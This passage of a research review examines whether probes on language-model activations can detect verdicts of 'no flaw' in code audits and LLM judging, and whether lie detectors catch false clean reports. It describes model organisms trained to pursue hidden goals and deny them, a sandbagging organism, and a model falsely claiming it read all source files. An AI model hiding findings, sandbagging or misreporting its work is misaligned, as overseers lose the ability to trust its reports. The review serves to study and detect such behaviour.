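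In seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion, more features marked bad summaries than good ones. When Gemma judged consistency, for example, 66 features marked bad summaries and 21 marked good ones. This suggests that the models mostly detect flaws, but Haldar and colleagues give two other possible reasons. The scoring instructions mostly describe faults that lower the score, and good summaries outnumber bad ones on three criteria, which makes features that mark bad ones easier to detect. On coherence, where the two groups were nearly equal in size, the pattern weakened in Gemma and reversed in Qwen.

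A consistent summary doesn't contradict its source, so the 21 features for good summaries could indicate that the model searched for contradictions and found none. They could equally indicate something visible in the text, such as sentences copied from the article. Automatic descriptions of Gemma's features mention numbers and code, not quality.

Haldar and colleagues also trained probes on these features to predict the experts' ratings. The probes agreed with the experts better than the written scores did in seven of eight cases. The largest difference was on fluency, where agreement for Gemma rose from −0.42 to 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the reason may be that the models and the experts applied different standards. The summaries were all in lower case, and the prompt told the models to look for formatting problems, so the models may have penalised the lower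 case while the experts ignored it. If so, the probe recovered the experts' standard from the activations rather than the model's own verdict.

Hidden information is more useful for some kinds of judgment than for others. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 LLM judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better. The judges chose the better answer 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations chose it 84.6% of the time. Much of the probes' accuracy came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

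But when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes did no better than the written scores. Safeguard reviews usually work this way, with one document judged against a standard. Copying activations between runs showed that the verdict on a pair forms a little over halfway through the network, while a rubric score forms in the last tenth. A probe for "adequate" may therefore have to read late layers, where the judgment is hard to separate from the word the model is about to write. Mukherjee and Sitaram say they have not shown that the judges used the information the probes found.

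Evaluation may also use some different components from factual recall. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) looks for components that five models use both when they rate something from 1 to 5 and when they answer in words such as "yes" or "no". Switching off these shared components made the models' ratings collapse. In four models, it generally lowered scores on knowledge tests less than switching off random components did. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on true-or-false factual claims rose from 81.5% to 84.0%, whereas switching off random components cut it to 48.0%. In Gemma-3-12B, judgment and knowledge overlapped more. So a truth probe that works on recalled facts may not work on evaluations, although such probes did transfer to short statements about acceptable behaviour.

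In one task, Feldhus and colleagues had models judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, which resembles a small "no flaw" judgment. They copied the shared components' activations from a prompt whose correct answer was the top rating into a yes/no prompt whose correct answer was "no". This changed the answer to "yes" in all or nearly all cases for two Qwen models, though with few examples. The answer changed in 25% of cases for Llama, 15% for the smaller Gemma model and none for the larger one. They think the later components that turn a judgment into an answer cause most of these failures, so a model could represent a sentence as acceptable and still answer "no".

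None of these four studies tests a verdict that a proof or a safeguard is adequate, or compares a judge that looked for flaws with one that did not. A first experiment could ask a model to judge one safety plan with a known weakness under both a lenient standard and a strict one. An internal signal that tracks what the model found should stay the same, while one that tracks the verdict "adequate" should change with the standard.

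## Code audits that report no vulnerability

Researchers have come closest to probing for a verdict of "no flaw" in work on code security, partly because public records of security fixes supply the labels. Each fix leaves two versions of a function, one with the flaw and one without it, that are usually otherwise identical. A probe that scores the flawed version higher can't be relying on the program's topic or the programmer's style, because both versions share them.

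The probes do fairly well at telling which of two versions of a function is worse, but poorly at telling whether a single function has a flaw. A developer who asks for a review needs the second kind of judgment.

### Ranking a flawed function above its fix

Wiryadi probed five open-weight models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The training pairs were Python functions with four kinds of flaw, all involving untrusted input. The test set was 234 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other kinds. The fix changed a single function in 147 of them, which makes for the cleanest comparison. The 61% to 67% success rate mentioned earlier is for those pairs.

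Wiryadi also asked the models directly, using a plain question, a question with worked examples, and a request to reason in writing before answering (*chain-of-thought* prompting). In 72% to 97% of pairs, the model wrote the same word, "yes" or "no", for both functions. It was right about both in only 1% to 13%. The probability that the model assigned to "yes" still differed slightly between the two versions, so it could rank them even when the written answers were the same. These are the shares of the 147 pairs that each method ranked correctly:

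| Model | Probe | Plain question | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 49.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 33.6% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 56.2% |

The probe leads in every row, but its lead over chain-of-thought is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. For the smaller Qwen model, the lead is 3.4 points, or about five pairs. So the evidence that activations contain information missing from the model's answers is fairly good when the model answers quickly, but weak when it reasons first.

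The probe also did better on the four kinds of flaw it had trained on. It classified 72% to 77% of new single functions correctly, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right about half the time. Wiryadi reports only rankings for unfamiliar kinds of flaw. The probe did no better than chance in preliminary runs on kinds of flaw that occur mainly in C and C++, and the reason is unclear.

### Verdicts that stay the same after the fix

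Larger models have the same habit of giving one answer to both versions. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, showed 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions to 68 models, including commercial ones. Each model saw one function at a time and judged it three times, and the majority verdict counted. The last column below follows from the others. It is the share of functions that were flawed among those the model cleared, in a test where half of all functions were flawed:

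| Model | Right on both | Flagged both | Cleared both | Wrong on both | Flawed among cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 47% |

Claude Opus 4.8 correctly labeled 44.8% of the fixed functions "not vulnerable." In about six out of ten of those cases, it also gave that label to the flawed version, so the label did not depend on the flaw being fixed.

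F1, the usual score for such tests, does not show this. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk accessed through an API, but a model that flagged every function would get the same score, 0.67.

To see how much a verdict depends on the flaw, Cichoń and Dmitruk compare each model with an imaginary one that ignores the code and flags any function with probability *p*. That model gets both verdicts right with probability

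*p*(1 − *p*)

and gets both wrong equally often. At *p* = 0.5, it is right on both versions of 25% of pairs, which is more than 65 of the 68 real models managed. The researchers therefore subtract the share of pairs a model got entirely wrong from the share it got entirely right. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet 64 of the 68 models gave the two versions the same verdict more often than they would have by guessing independently on each. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text the two versions share determines the verdict. A model would produce this pattern if, for example, it flagged any function that handles memory in a complicated way and cleared any function that looks routine.

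The test is hard because some flaws are visible only in the code that calls a function. Nobody measured how well people do on these pairs. A fixed function may also have a second flaw, so flagging both versions would then be correct. An agent that can search the whole program and run tests has much more information.

### Why a ranking can't certify one file

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) shows the contrast between comparing versions and judging single functions most sharply. Melo, Catarino and colleagues studied eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on C code from three datasets. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation for fixed functions from the average for flawed ones, the same method used to find a truth direction. In 87% to 88% of new pairs, the flawed function lay further along the resulting direction than its fix.

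Classifying functions one at a time was much harder. The best linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.648, and a small nonlinear probe did no better. The models do represent what kind of flaw a function has. When every function was flawed and the probe only had to tell two kinds apart, the median AUROC was 0.877.

A small example shows how a direction can order pairs well and still fail on single functions. Suppose a probe gives these scores to five functions, before and after a fix:

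| Function | Fixed version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 22 |
| C | 30 | 32 |
| D | 40 | 42 |
| E | 50 | 52 |

The flawed version scores higher in every pair, so the probe orders 100% of pairs correctly. AUROC compares each flawed version with all five fixed versions, and the flawed one scores higher in only 15 of the 25 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.60. To catch all five flaws, a developer would have to flag every function that scores 12 or more, which includes four of the five fixed ones.

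The flaw adds 2 points to the score, while the choice of function changes it by up to 40. One can estimate the same imbalance in the real data with a simple model. Let a fixed function's score be *b* + *e* and a flawed one's be *b* + *δ* + *e*. Here *b* is a level shared by both versions, *δ* is the effect of the flaw, and *e* is noise that differs between versions. Comparing the two versions cancels *b*. If *b* and *e* follow bell curves with standard deviations *σ*_b and *σ*_e, then

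P(pair ordered correctly) = Φ(*δ* / (√2 *σ*_e))

AUROC = Φ(*δ* / √(2(*σ*_b² + *σ*_e²)))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value falls below *z*. An ordering rate of 87.5% corresponds to *z* = 1.15, and an AUROC of 0.648 to *z* = 0.38. The first is about three times the second, so *σ*_b² + *σ*_e² is about nine times *σ*_e². Roughly 89% of the variance in scores would then come from which function it is, and not from anything that distinguishes its two versions. This is only a rough estimate, because Melo and colleagues obtained the two figures by slightly different methods.

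A better ranking would not solve the problem. Any two versions of a function can be ranked, even if both are clean or both are flawed, so the version with the lower score isn't necessarily safe. A developer with a single file also has no corrected version to compare it with. Melo and colleagues suggest using the direction on proposed changes, where the code before the edit can be compared with the code after it. That could catch a flaw the edit introduces, but not one that was already there.

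In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a more elaborate probe to score each function on its own. Their prompt contained the function and security context, such as which inputs an attacker controls and any warnings from a *static analyser* (a program that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it). The probe reads four layers and learns which code tokens to weight most. On 435 test pairs, its accuracy was 58.9% to 60.0% across three models, and it flagged about 40% of the clean functions. It labelled both versions correctly in 20% to 22% of pairs.

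The same models' direct yes-or-no verdicts were 7 to 9 points less accurate. Two detectors that run a model as an agent, taking minutes per function instead of about a second, reached at most 59.2% with these models. The probe therefore performs well for the little compute it uses, but its "clean" result is only weak evidence that a function has no flaw. If one function in five has a flaw, a clean score from the best version of the probe lowers the risk from 20% to about 14%. The thorough search in this reference's opening example lowered it to 2.4%.

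Even 60% may be too high an estimate for new code. The probe's accuracy was 6 points higher on held-out parts of Lbath and Amini's development data, and they attribute the drop on the test functions to those functions being newer.

### Length, added checks and simple code metrics

A security fix often adds code, such as a check on the size of an input. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, the fixed version was longer 87.5% of the time. A rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable is therefore more accurate than every probe they trained, since the probes ordered between 76% and 83% of pairs correctly.

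On 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%, the median probe still ordered 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that uses only word frequencies. So the probes detect more than length. But on the 125 pairs in which the fix removed code, the median fell to 55%, close to guessing. The probes seem to respond mainly to the code that fixes tend to add.

Whether a check is present is a relevant clue, because a missing check is often the flaw. But a low-risk score could come from the presence of something that looks like a check, whether or not it stops an attack. This would reverse the usual picture of absence, because "clean" code would have a visible sign that "flawed" code lacks.

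In Melo and colleagues' main dataset, by contrast, flawed code is 20% longer on average. After they removed the influence of length from the activations, the AUROC for single functions stayed at about 0.65, but the 87% to 88% for pairs comes from uncorrected activations. They also acknowledge that the direction may partly represent the difference between code before and after any edit. Pairs from edits that only tidy the code could test this, but such data are scarce for C.

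In one of the models, the direction is almost identical from layer 3 to layer 23, and it orders pairs about as well at layer 3 as in later layers. By contrast, Poulis and colleagues found that counting and arithmetic statements separated into true and false only in later layers. The early signal is another reason to think the direction reflects what the code looks like rather than a conclusion the model has worked out.

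Older detectors have a similar weakness. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, computed 23 simple measures for each function, such as the number of loops, local variables and memory operations. A classifier that used only these measures reached an F1 of 20.3% on a large collection in which fewer than 3% of functions are vulnerable, while the best of five language models fine-tuned for the task reached 20.7%. A single measure was enough to achieve more than 90% of that performance.

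Weissberg and colleagues also found that changing a measure tended to shift the language models' predictions by a corresponding amount. The fine-tuned models are small (the best has 125 million parameters), so this result provides little evidence about current systems. It is still relevant to the labels, because complex functions have more flaws and a probe trained to separate vulnerable functions from others could therefore succeed by detecting complexity.

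In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to predict simple code features from the activations at each layer of two language models. The classifiers' accuracy gave a fair estimate of how precisely a fine-tuned version of the model would identify vulnerabilities, with an average error of 8.68%.

Pairing cancels whatever the two versions share, but not what the fix changes. Good transfer is also ambiguous evidence. In Melo and colleagues' study, a direction learned from one family of flaws correctly ordered 83.9% of pairs from other families on average. Lbath and Amini's probe lost only 1 to 3 points of accuracy on projects outside its training data. A general representation of danger would explain both results, but so would a habit that most programmers share, such as fixing flaws by adding a check.

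### Signals before the model writes any code

Some probes predict whether a model's code will be correct before the model writes it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming tasks and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe on these activations predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.881. Removing the linear effect of prompt length reduced this to 0.842, while prompt length alone gave 0.657.

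Much of this could be the difficulty of the task, which can be inferred from the prompt. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) hold the task constant by comparing a model's activations for correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. They derive a correctness direction from the difference. In four models, ranking candidate solutions by this direction worked better than ranking them by the probability the model assigned to them or by its stated confidence.

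*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) reports that tiny changes to a programming prompt, sometimes to a single character, can turn secure output into vulnerable output. Probes were then trained on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether the code would be both working and secure. They did better on flaws in handling untrusted input (mean AUROC 0.753) than on flaws that come from one unsafe setting, such as a weak encryption method (0.674).

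Their explanation is that safe input handling usually requires an extra step, which the model plans before it starts writing, whereas it can leave the choice of a setting until it reaches that word. If so, a signal may exist only when the model makes the decision. In an audit, a probe that reads too early could likewise miss a judgment that the model forms later.

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, also tested whether such directions affect what a model does. They trained probes on three Qwen2.5-Coder models to detect nine kinds of code flaw. The probes classified 69% to 82% of functions correctly, while the models' own answers were right 40% to 51% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model usually answered that code was secure, and it classified 74% of the secure functions correctly but only 23% of the vulnerable ones.

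Yu and colleagues then steered the models away from the vulnerable side while the models wrote code. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of secure programs rose from 76.8% to as much as 85.7%. Steering toward the vulnerable side changed little, and with two of the four kinds of correction the share even rose slightly. These results are evidence that the directions influence how the model writes code, but not that they influence what it concludes when it reviews code. Cichoń and Dmitruk list the effect of such steering on a written verdict as an open question.

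### A property of the code or the outcome of a search

Apart from those that read a prompt, these probes detect something about the code in front of the model. An empty-search judgment is something about the model. The two come apart in ordinary cases:

| What happened | Ideal probe for flaws | Ideal probe for empty searches |
|---|---|---|
| The model searched a clean file and found nothing | Low | High |
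| The model translated the comments in a clean file and never looked for flaws | Low | Low |
| The model searched a flawed file and missed the flaw | High | High |
| The model searched a flawed file and found the flaw | High | Low |

A probe that detected flaws well would be more valuable to a developer, because it would catch flaws that the model missed. But its success would not show that the model had made any judgment, because the labels in the paired studies come from the history of the code. Training therefore rewards a probe for identifying which version of the code it was given, regardless of whether the model looked for a flaw or what it concluded.

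Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on 67 versions of open models. The probes' accuracy was nearly the same across all of them, even though some of the models flag almost everything as vulnerable and others clear almost everything. This suggests that the probes did not detect the models' verdicts, because their accuracy should then have varied with those verdicts.

Most of the probes also read the wrong tokens to detect a conclusion about the whole file. For most of the five models, Wiryadi's probes use the highest activation values among the function's tokens. Lbath and Amini's probe learns which code tokens matter. Replacing that with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, which they take as evidence that signs of a flaw lie in a few tokens. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) names two common choices for probes of this kind, the last token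 and an average over the response. The last token is more likely to hold a conclusion about the whole file. Melo and colleagues got their best results by averaging over all tokens instead.

REVA is the clearest example, because the model never reaches a verdict. Lbath and Amini stop the computation after the deepest layer that the probe reads, so the model writes nothing and any checking happens in a single pass over the code. The probe's output is best understood as a new verdict, which the researchers train the probe to produce from the model's representation of the code.

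One result hints that the model's task makes a difference. Yu and colleagues trained some probes on activations from the code alone, and others on activations from a prompt that also included examples of vulnerable and secure code. Adding the examples raised probe accuracy from 66% to 69% in the smallest model, from 68% to 79% in the middle one, and from 75% to 82% in the largest. If the examples led the model to look for the flaw, part of the signal depends on looking. But the examples also supply information about the flaw, and the probes were still classifying code as vulnerable or secure, so they didn't test whether the model had searched.

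*Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations they are given, have not helped so far. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave oracles the activations from six models and asked whether the function contained a vulnerability. The oracles ranked only 43% to 52% of pairs correctly. For three of the models, the oracle answered "no" for 60% to 95% of functions, so "no" is close to its default answer.

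Model size is another reason for caution. Most of the paired probes comparing a function with its fixed version come from models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, whose own verdicts on these tests are often near chance. A model that can't recognise a flaw has no reliable search result to represent. Far more capable systems find previously unknown flaws in real software. Melo and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example and leave open whether larger models organise the information in the same way.

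A stronger model might represent its verdict on the code more clearly than a small model does. It might also combine evidence from several files, which a probe on a single function can't capture. Outside researchers can't check this on closed models because they can't access the activations.

### How agents reach a verdict during an audit

An agent audits code in many steps, and its log shows when its written reasoning starts to favour one answer. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on a system for analysing such logs, followed four agents as they checked 2,737 warnings from a static analyser. Each agent had to decide whether a warning was a real vulnerability or a false alarm, and could take up to 20 steps to read files, search the code and look up definitions. The benchmark labelled 89% of the warnings as false alarms.

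Dar took 300 runs from each agent and had a separate model classify the reasoning 60% of the way through. The last column gives the share of runs that ended with a verdict of "vulnerable":

| Agent | Leans "vulnerable" | Leans "false alarm" | No lean yet | Ends "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 29% | 49% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 7% | 83% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 18% | 73% | 47% |
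| DeepSeek R1 | 17% | 8% | 74% | 50% |

Most runs gave no sign of a verdict until late. When the reasoning leaned one way, the final verdict agreed with it 90% of the time. This could mean the agents commit to a verdict only once they have good evidence, or that they rarely change their minds after committing. The logs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A probe could show whether an agent's activations favour a verdict long before its text does. If they do, a researcher could check whether the later steps still affect the outcome. If those steps can't change the verdict, the agent is hardly searching, however many files it opens. DeepSeek R1 would suit this experiment because its weights are public, but Dar's analysis uses only text.

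The agents' verdicts were not very reliable. Dar sampled 1,546 verdicts of "vulnerable" and found that they were right 18% of the time when the agent showed how an attacker's input could reach the code, and 9% of the time when it only pointed to a risky pattern. Since 11% of all warnings were real, a verdict based only on a risky pattern was no better than picking a warning at random.

Dar doesn't report what share of the warnings that agents dismissed were real vulnerabilities, but the other figures imply roughly 9%, compared with 11% of all warnings before the audit. The agents called about half of the warnings vulnerable, and about 13% of those verdicts were right. Mislabeled code may partly explain these poor results. A single repository accounts for almost half of the warnings that all four agents got wrong, and Dar notes that the code there looks exploitable even though the benchmark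 mostly lists it as safe.

The steps an agent took were a poor guide to its verdict. Two different agents working on the same warning behaved far more alike (a similarity of 0.58) than one agent working on two different warnings (0.29). Pairs of agents that reached opposite verdicts investigated almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same pattern, but one reported a vulnerability and the other a false alarm. A log can therefore show what an agent examined but not how the agent judged it, so a probe would have to detect that judgment.

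Between 4% and 14% of verdicts came directly after a failed search or file read. In those cases, three of the agents said "vulnerable" 38% of the time, down from their usual 47% to 50%, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no such drop. The drop occurred only for warnings that were false alarms, so treating the empty result as evidence seems to have helped.

An empty search can also lead an agent to report a flaw. If it looks for a safeguard and finds none, it may naturally conclude that the code is exposed. Dar found agents that took "no security patterns found" as confirmation that the code lacked a protection, and others that announced a confirmed vulnerability right after a failed search. A probe that detected "searched and found nothing" would therefore also need to distinguish searches for an attack, where finding nothing supports a clean verdict, from searches for a safeguard.

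An agent can also be misled about the search itself. In a separate case involving a company's own agents, a search tool silently failed on valid search patterns and returned no matches. Even a probe that read the agents' judgment perfectly would have indicated that the search found nothing, though what they were looking for could still have been in the code.

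## When a report of finding nothing is false

An agent whose search tool silently fails may report in good faith that it found nothing. A model can also write "no vulnerabilities found" about code that it knows is flawed. *Lie detectors*, which are methods for predicting whether a model's statement contradicts what the model believes, might distinguish these cases. Some are probes, and others use the model's output probabilities or its written reasoning.

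### Three false clean reports

Suppose a file has one serious flaw, and a model replies that it reviewed the whole file and found no vulnerabilities. The reply could be wrong for three reasons:

- *Hidden finding*: the model found the flaw and leaves it out.
- *Claimed search*: the model never looked for flaws but says that it did.
- *Honest miss*: the model looked and did not recognise the flaw.

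In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false. Statements that are true but misleading don't count. A model that never looked for vulnerabilities can truthfully say "I found no vulnerabilities." Its reply is false only if it also claims to have reviewed the file, so without that claim, a lie detector may have nothing to detect.

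An overseer can get a clearer statement by asking follow-up questions, as many lie-detection studies do. If the model sticks to its story, a perfect lie detector would give these results:

| What happened | "Did you find a flaw?" "No." | "Did you check the whole file?" "Yes." |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden finding | Lie | Honest |
| Claimed search | Honest | Lie |
| Honest miss | Honest | Honest |
| Careful review of a clean file | Honest | Honest |

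The last two rows are the same because a model that honestly misses a flaw believes its report. In this reference's opening example, if a lie detector ruled out the other two cases, there would still be a 2.4% chance that the file is flawed, all from honest misses.

The result for a claimed search assumes that the model represents that it did not look. Under the missing-signal hypothesis, the model may not represent this. "I checked the whole file" would then be false without contradicting anything the model represents, so it would not be a lie.

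In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which a star marked the right answer, then put the star on a wrong answer. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the fact that the star decided the answer. If so, the model is inventing a plausible reason without concealing anything.

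A lie detector could therefore help test the two hypotheses. If it reliably flagged false claims of having searched, and the text alone didn't show that they were false, that would be good evidence that the model keeps some record of whether it searched. No published study appears to have tested this.

### When does a model believe something?

Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if it passes any one of three tests:

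1. *Contextual evidence*: the text so far contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it.
2. *Neutral elicitation*: something in the prompt pushes the model to deny the statement, but the model asserts it when the researcher removes that pressure.
3. *Training-instilled belief*: the model could not have done well in training without treating the statement as true. This covers common knowledge as well as goals that researchers have trained into a model.

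A *contextual falsehood* contradicts evidence in the context, so anyone with the transcript can identify it. All other falsehoods are *introspective falsehoods*, and identifying one requires knowing something about the particular model. Hollinsworth and colleagues make a partial exception for well-known facts, since we can assume almost any model has learned them.

"No bugs found" is a contextual falsehood if the transcript contains a static analyser's confirmed report of a bug, or if the model's own written reasoning identifies one. Claude Fable 5's claim to have read the full source was also a contextual falsehood, because it had opened only 41 of 100 files. A second model could catch these falsehoods by reading the transcript. If a model notices a flaw, writes nothing about it, and then denies finding one, the denial is an introspective falsehood.

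The contextual test could mislabel honest misses if it counted flawed code as clear evidence of its own flaw. The training data in *Telling FIBS* include 404 such cases among 163,016 transcripts. In each, the final reply contains an error, usually a bug that another model planted in the code, and the error is labeled a knowing falsehood. That label is correct only if the probed model notices the error.

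For claims about past actions, the labelling rules treat the transcript as a complete record, so any action it doesn't mention counts as not having happened. This works for an agent that opens files with tools. But when the file is already in the model's input, the model can check it without leaving a record, and a literal reading of the rule would make "I checked every function" false whether or not the model had checked. Hopkins and colleagues' rules instead favour "not a lie" when a claim is unsupported but nothing contradicts it, which also wouldn't distinguish a real search from a false claim of one.

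Neutral elicitation doesn't need such a record. Hollinsworth and colleagues used it with multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times. They added a note saying that the answer key marked a particular option, which sometimes differed from the model's original answer. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in "Yes" as its reply. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, their main probe separated true and false replies almost perfectly.

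This is encouraging for claimed searches because the reply is about how the model reached its answer. But the false replies all followed an answer that the model would normally consider wrong, so the probe could have relied on the model's knowledge of the subject rather than on any record of the answer key's influence.

von Klinski and colleagues use a related idea, *default belief*, in their role-play tests. A model's default belief is what it says consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, which they check with five sampled answers. Any statement that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing. So if a prompt casts the model as a salesperson for the software, "it has no bugs" is a lie if the ordinary assistant consistently reports a bug. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, since the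 user gets the same false information either way.

The concept of default belief works better for facts than for searches, because a model's search can succeed in one run and fail in the next. If a model finds a certain flaw in 90% of neutral reviews, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding the flaw in all of five reviews and a 35% chance of finding it in all of ten. If it finds the flaw only half the time, the chance for five reviews is about 3%. A researcher who requires consistent answers would therefore keep mostly flaws that the model finds easily.

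Neutral runs also establish only what a model can find. On a particular occasion, the model might claim a search that it skipped, or honestly miss a flaw that it usually catches. Its "no bugs found" would still contradict its default belief, so the researcher would mislabel either case as a hidden finding.

Researchers could in principle get more reliable labels by training a model to recognise hard-coded passwords and never report them. Such a model would be a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known trait so that they can test a detector on it.

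Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, warn that a model trained to make false statements may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A code-reviewing model trained this way might likewise learn to write "no bugs found" whenever it sees a password, without representing the password as a flaw.

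### Denials of a hidden goal

No published study appears to have tested a lie detector on a reviewer that hides a finding. The nearest evidence comes from model organisms that pursue a hidden goal and deny having one. In a FAR.AI study, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight of these, all built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

They trained their probes on FIBS, the collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a knowing falsehood. Most end with a question about an earlier answer, such as whether it was truthful. One group of 4,034 deals with tool results. In one, a customer asks whether their account is in good standing, the lookup fails because of a fraud review, and the assistant says the account is fine. In others, the assistant misstates what it did earlier. The training data therefore cover something close to a claimed search, although mainly where the transcript reveals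 the falsehood.

The main probe is a small transformer that reads six layers of the model across the whole final question and answer. For each hidden-goal organism, the researchers trained a separate copy on that organism's activations. They then tested it as follows:

1. They asked the organism about a hidden goal and recorded its denial.
2. They removed the organism's written reasoning from the transcript.
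3. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the transcript with "Yes" filled in as the reply.
4. They scored it again with "No" filled in and subtracted this score from the first.

In one test, two organisms each denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A monitor that reads only the text could not make this distinction. The organisms have different weights, so their activations could differ for reasons other than lying, but the researchers had not trained the probe to tell organisms apart.

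One organism allows a cleaner comparison because a single line in the prompt determines whether it has the goal. When the line said that the user was an enterprise customer, the organism steered its answers about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional company, on 158 of 159 test questions. It never did so when the line said that the user was on the free tier. In both cases, it denied having a hidden goal.

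The probe flagged 94% of the enterprise lies and about 2% of honest answers. At the same threshold, it flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials, which were true. But it tended to score those denials higher than honest answers about other goals (AUROC 0.75), so it may respond partly to the topic, even when the organism's denial is true.

The table below compares each organism's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of goals it does not have. In the last column, the conversation first includes an example of the hidden behaviour:

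| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms | AUROC after an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.98 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.99 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.88 |
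| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.93 |
| Gives wrong answers to maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.93 |

A probe can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. The median organism's probe caught 40% of the lies. If 10 of 100 denials were lies, such a probe would catch four of them and flag about two honest denials. Six of the roughly 94 remaining denials would still be lies, so the risk would fall only from 10% to about 6%.

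A simpler method matched the probe's median AUROC of 0.91. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "No" and "Yes". An overseer who can see a model's output probabilities might therefore get most of this information without a probe.

The exception is the organism that answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't clearly believe it has this goal when nothing in the conversation brings the goal up. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is trained to underperform, whereas other organisms state the hidden fact directly, for example that the user is male. When the researchers put a maths question and the organism's own wrong answer before the denial, the AUROC rose from 63% to 93%.

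This fits their explanation, but the wrong answer could also have helped the probe directly. The honest denials in this test followed questions on other subjects, which the organism had not been trained to answer badly. The probe may have detected the earlier misbehaviour rather than the lie about it.

### Why an earlier study found much weaker detection

Four months earlier, Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had reported much worse results on many of the same organisms. They built 13 organisms from two Qwen models, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. For each organism, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected the Qwen model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model tidy up the responses. They then trained the Qwen model on the tidied responses without the prompt.

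The researchers verified the organisms' beliefs more carefully than most earlier studies did. They counted a denial as a lie only if the organism's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also gave some organisms new tasks in which the belief mattered indirectly. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires choosing a masculine or feminine form. Organisms trained to believe they knew the user's gender acted on that belief in 60% of such tasks for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one.

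Cooney and colleagues compared three detectors on these trained lies and on lies that ordinary models told because a prompt asked or pressured them to. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. All the figures are medians:

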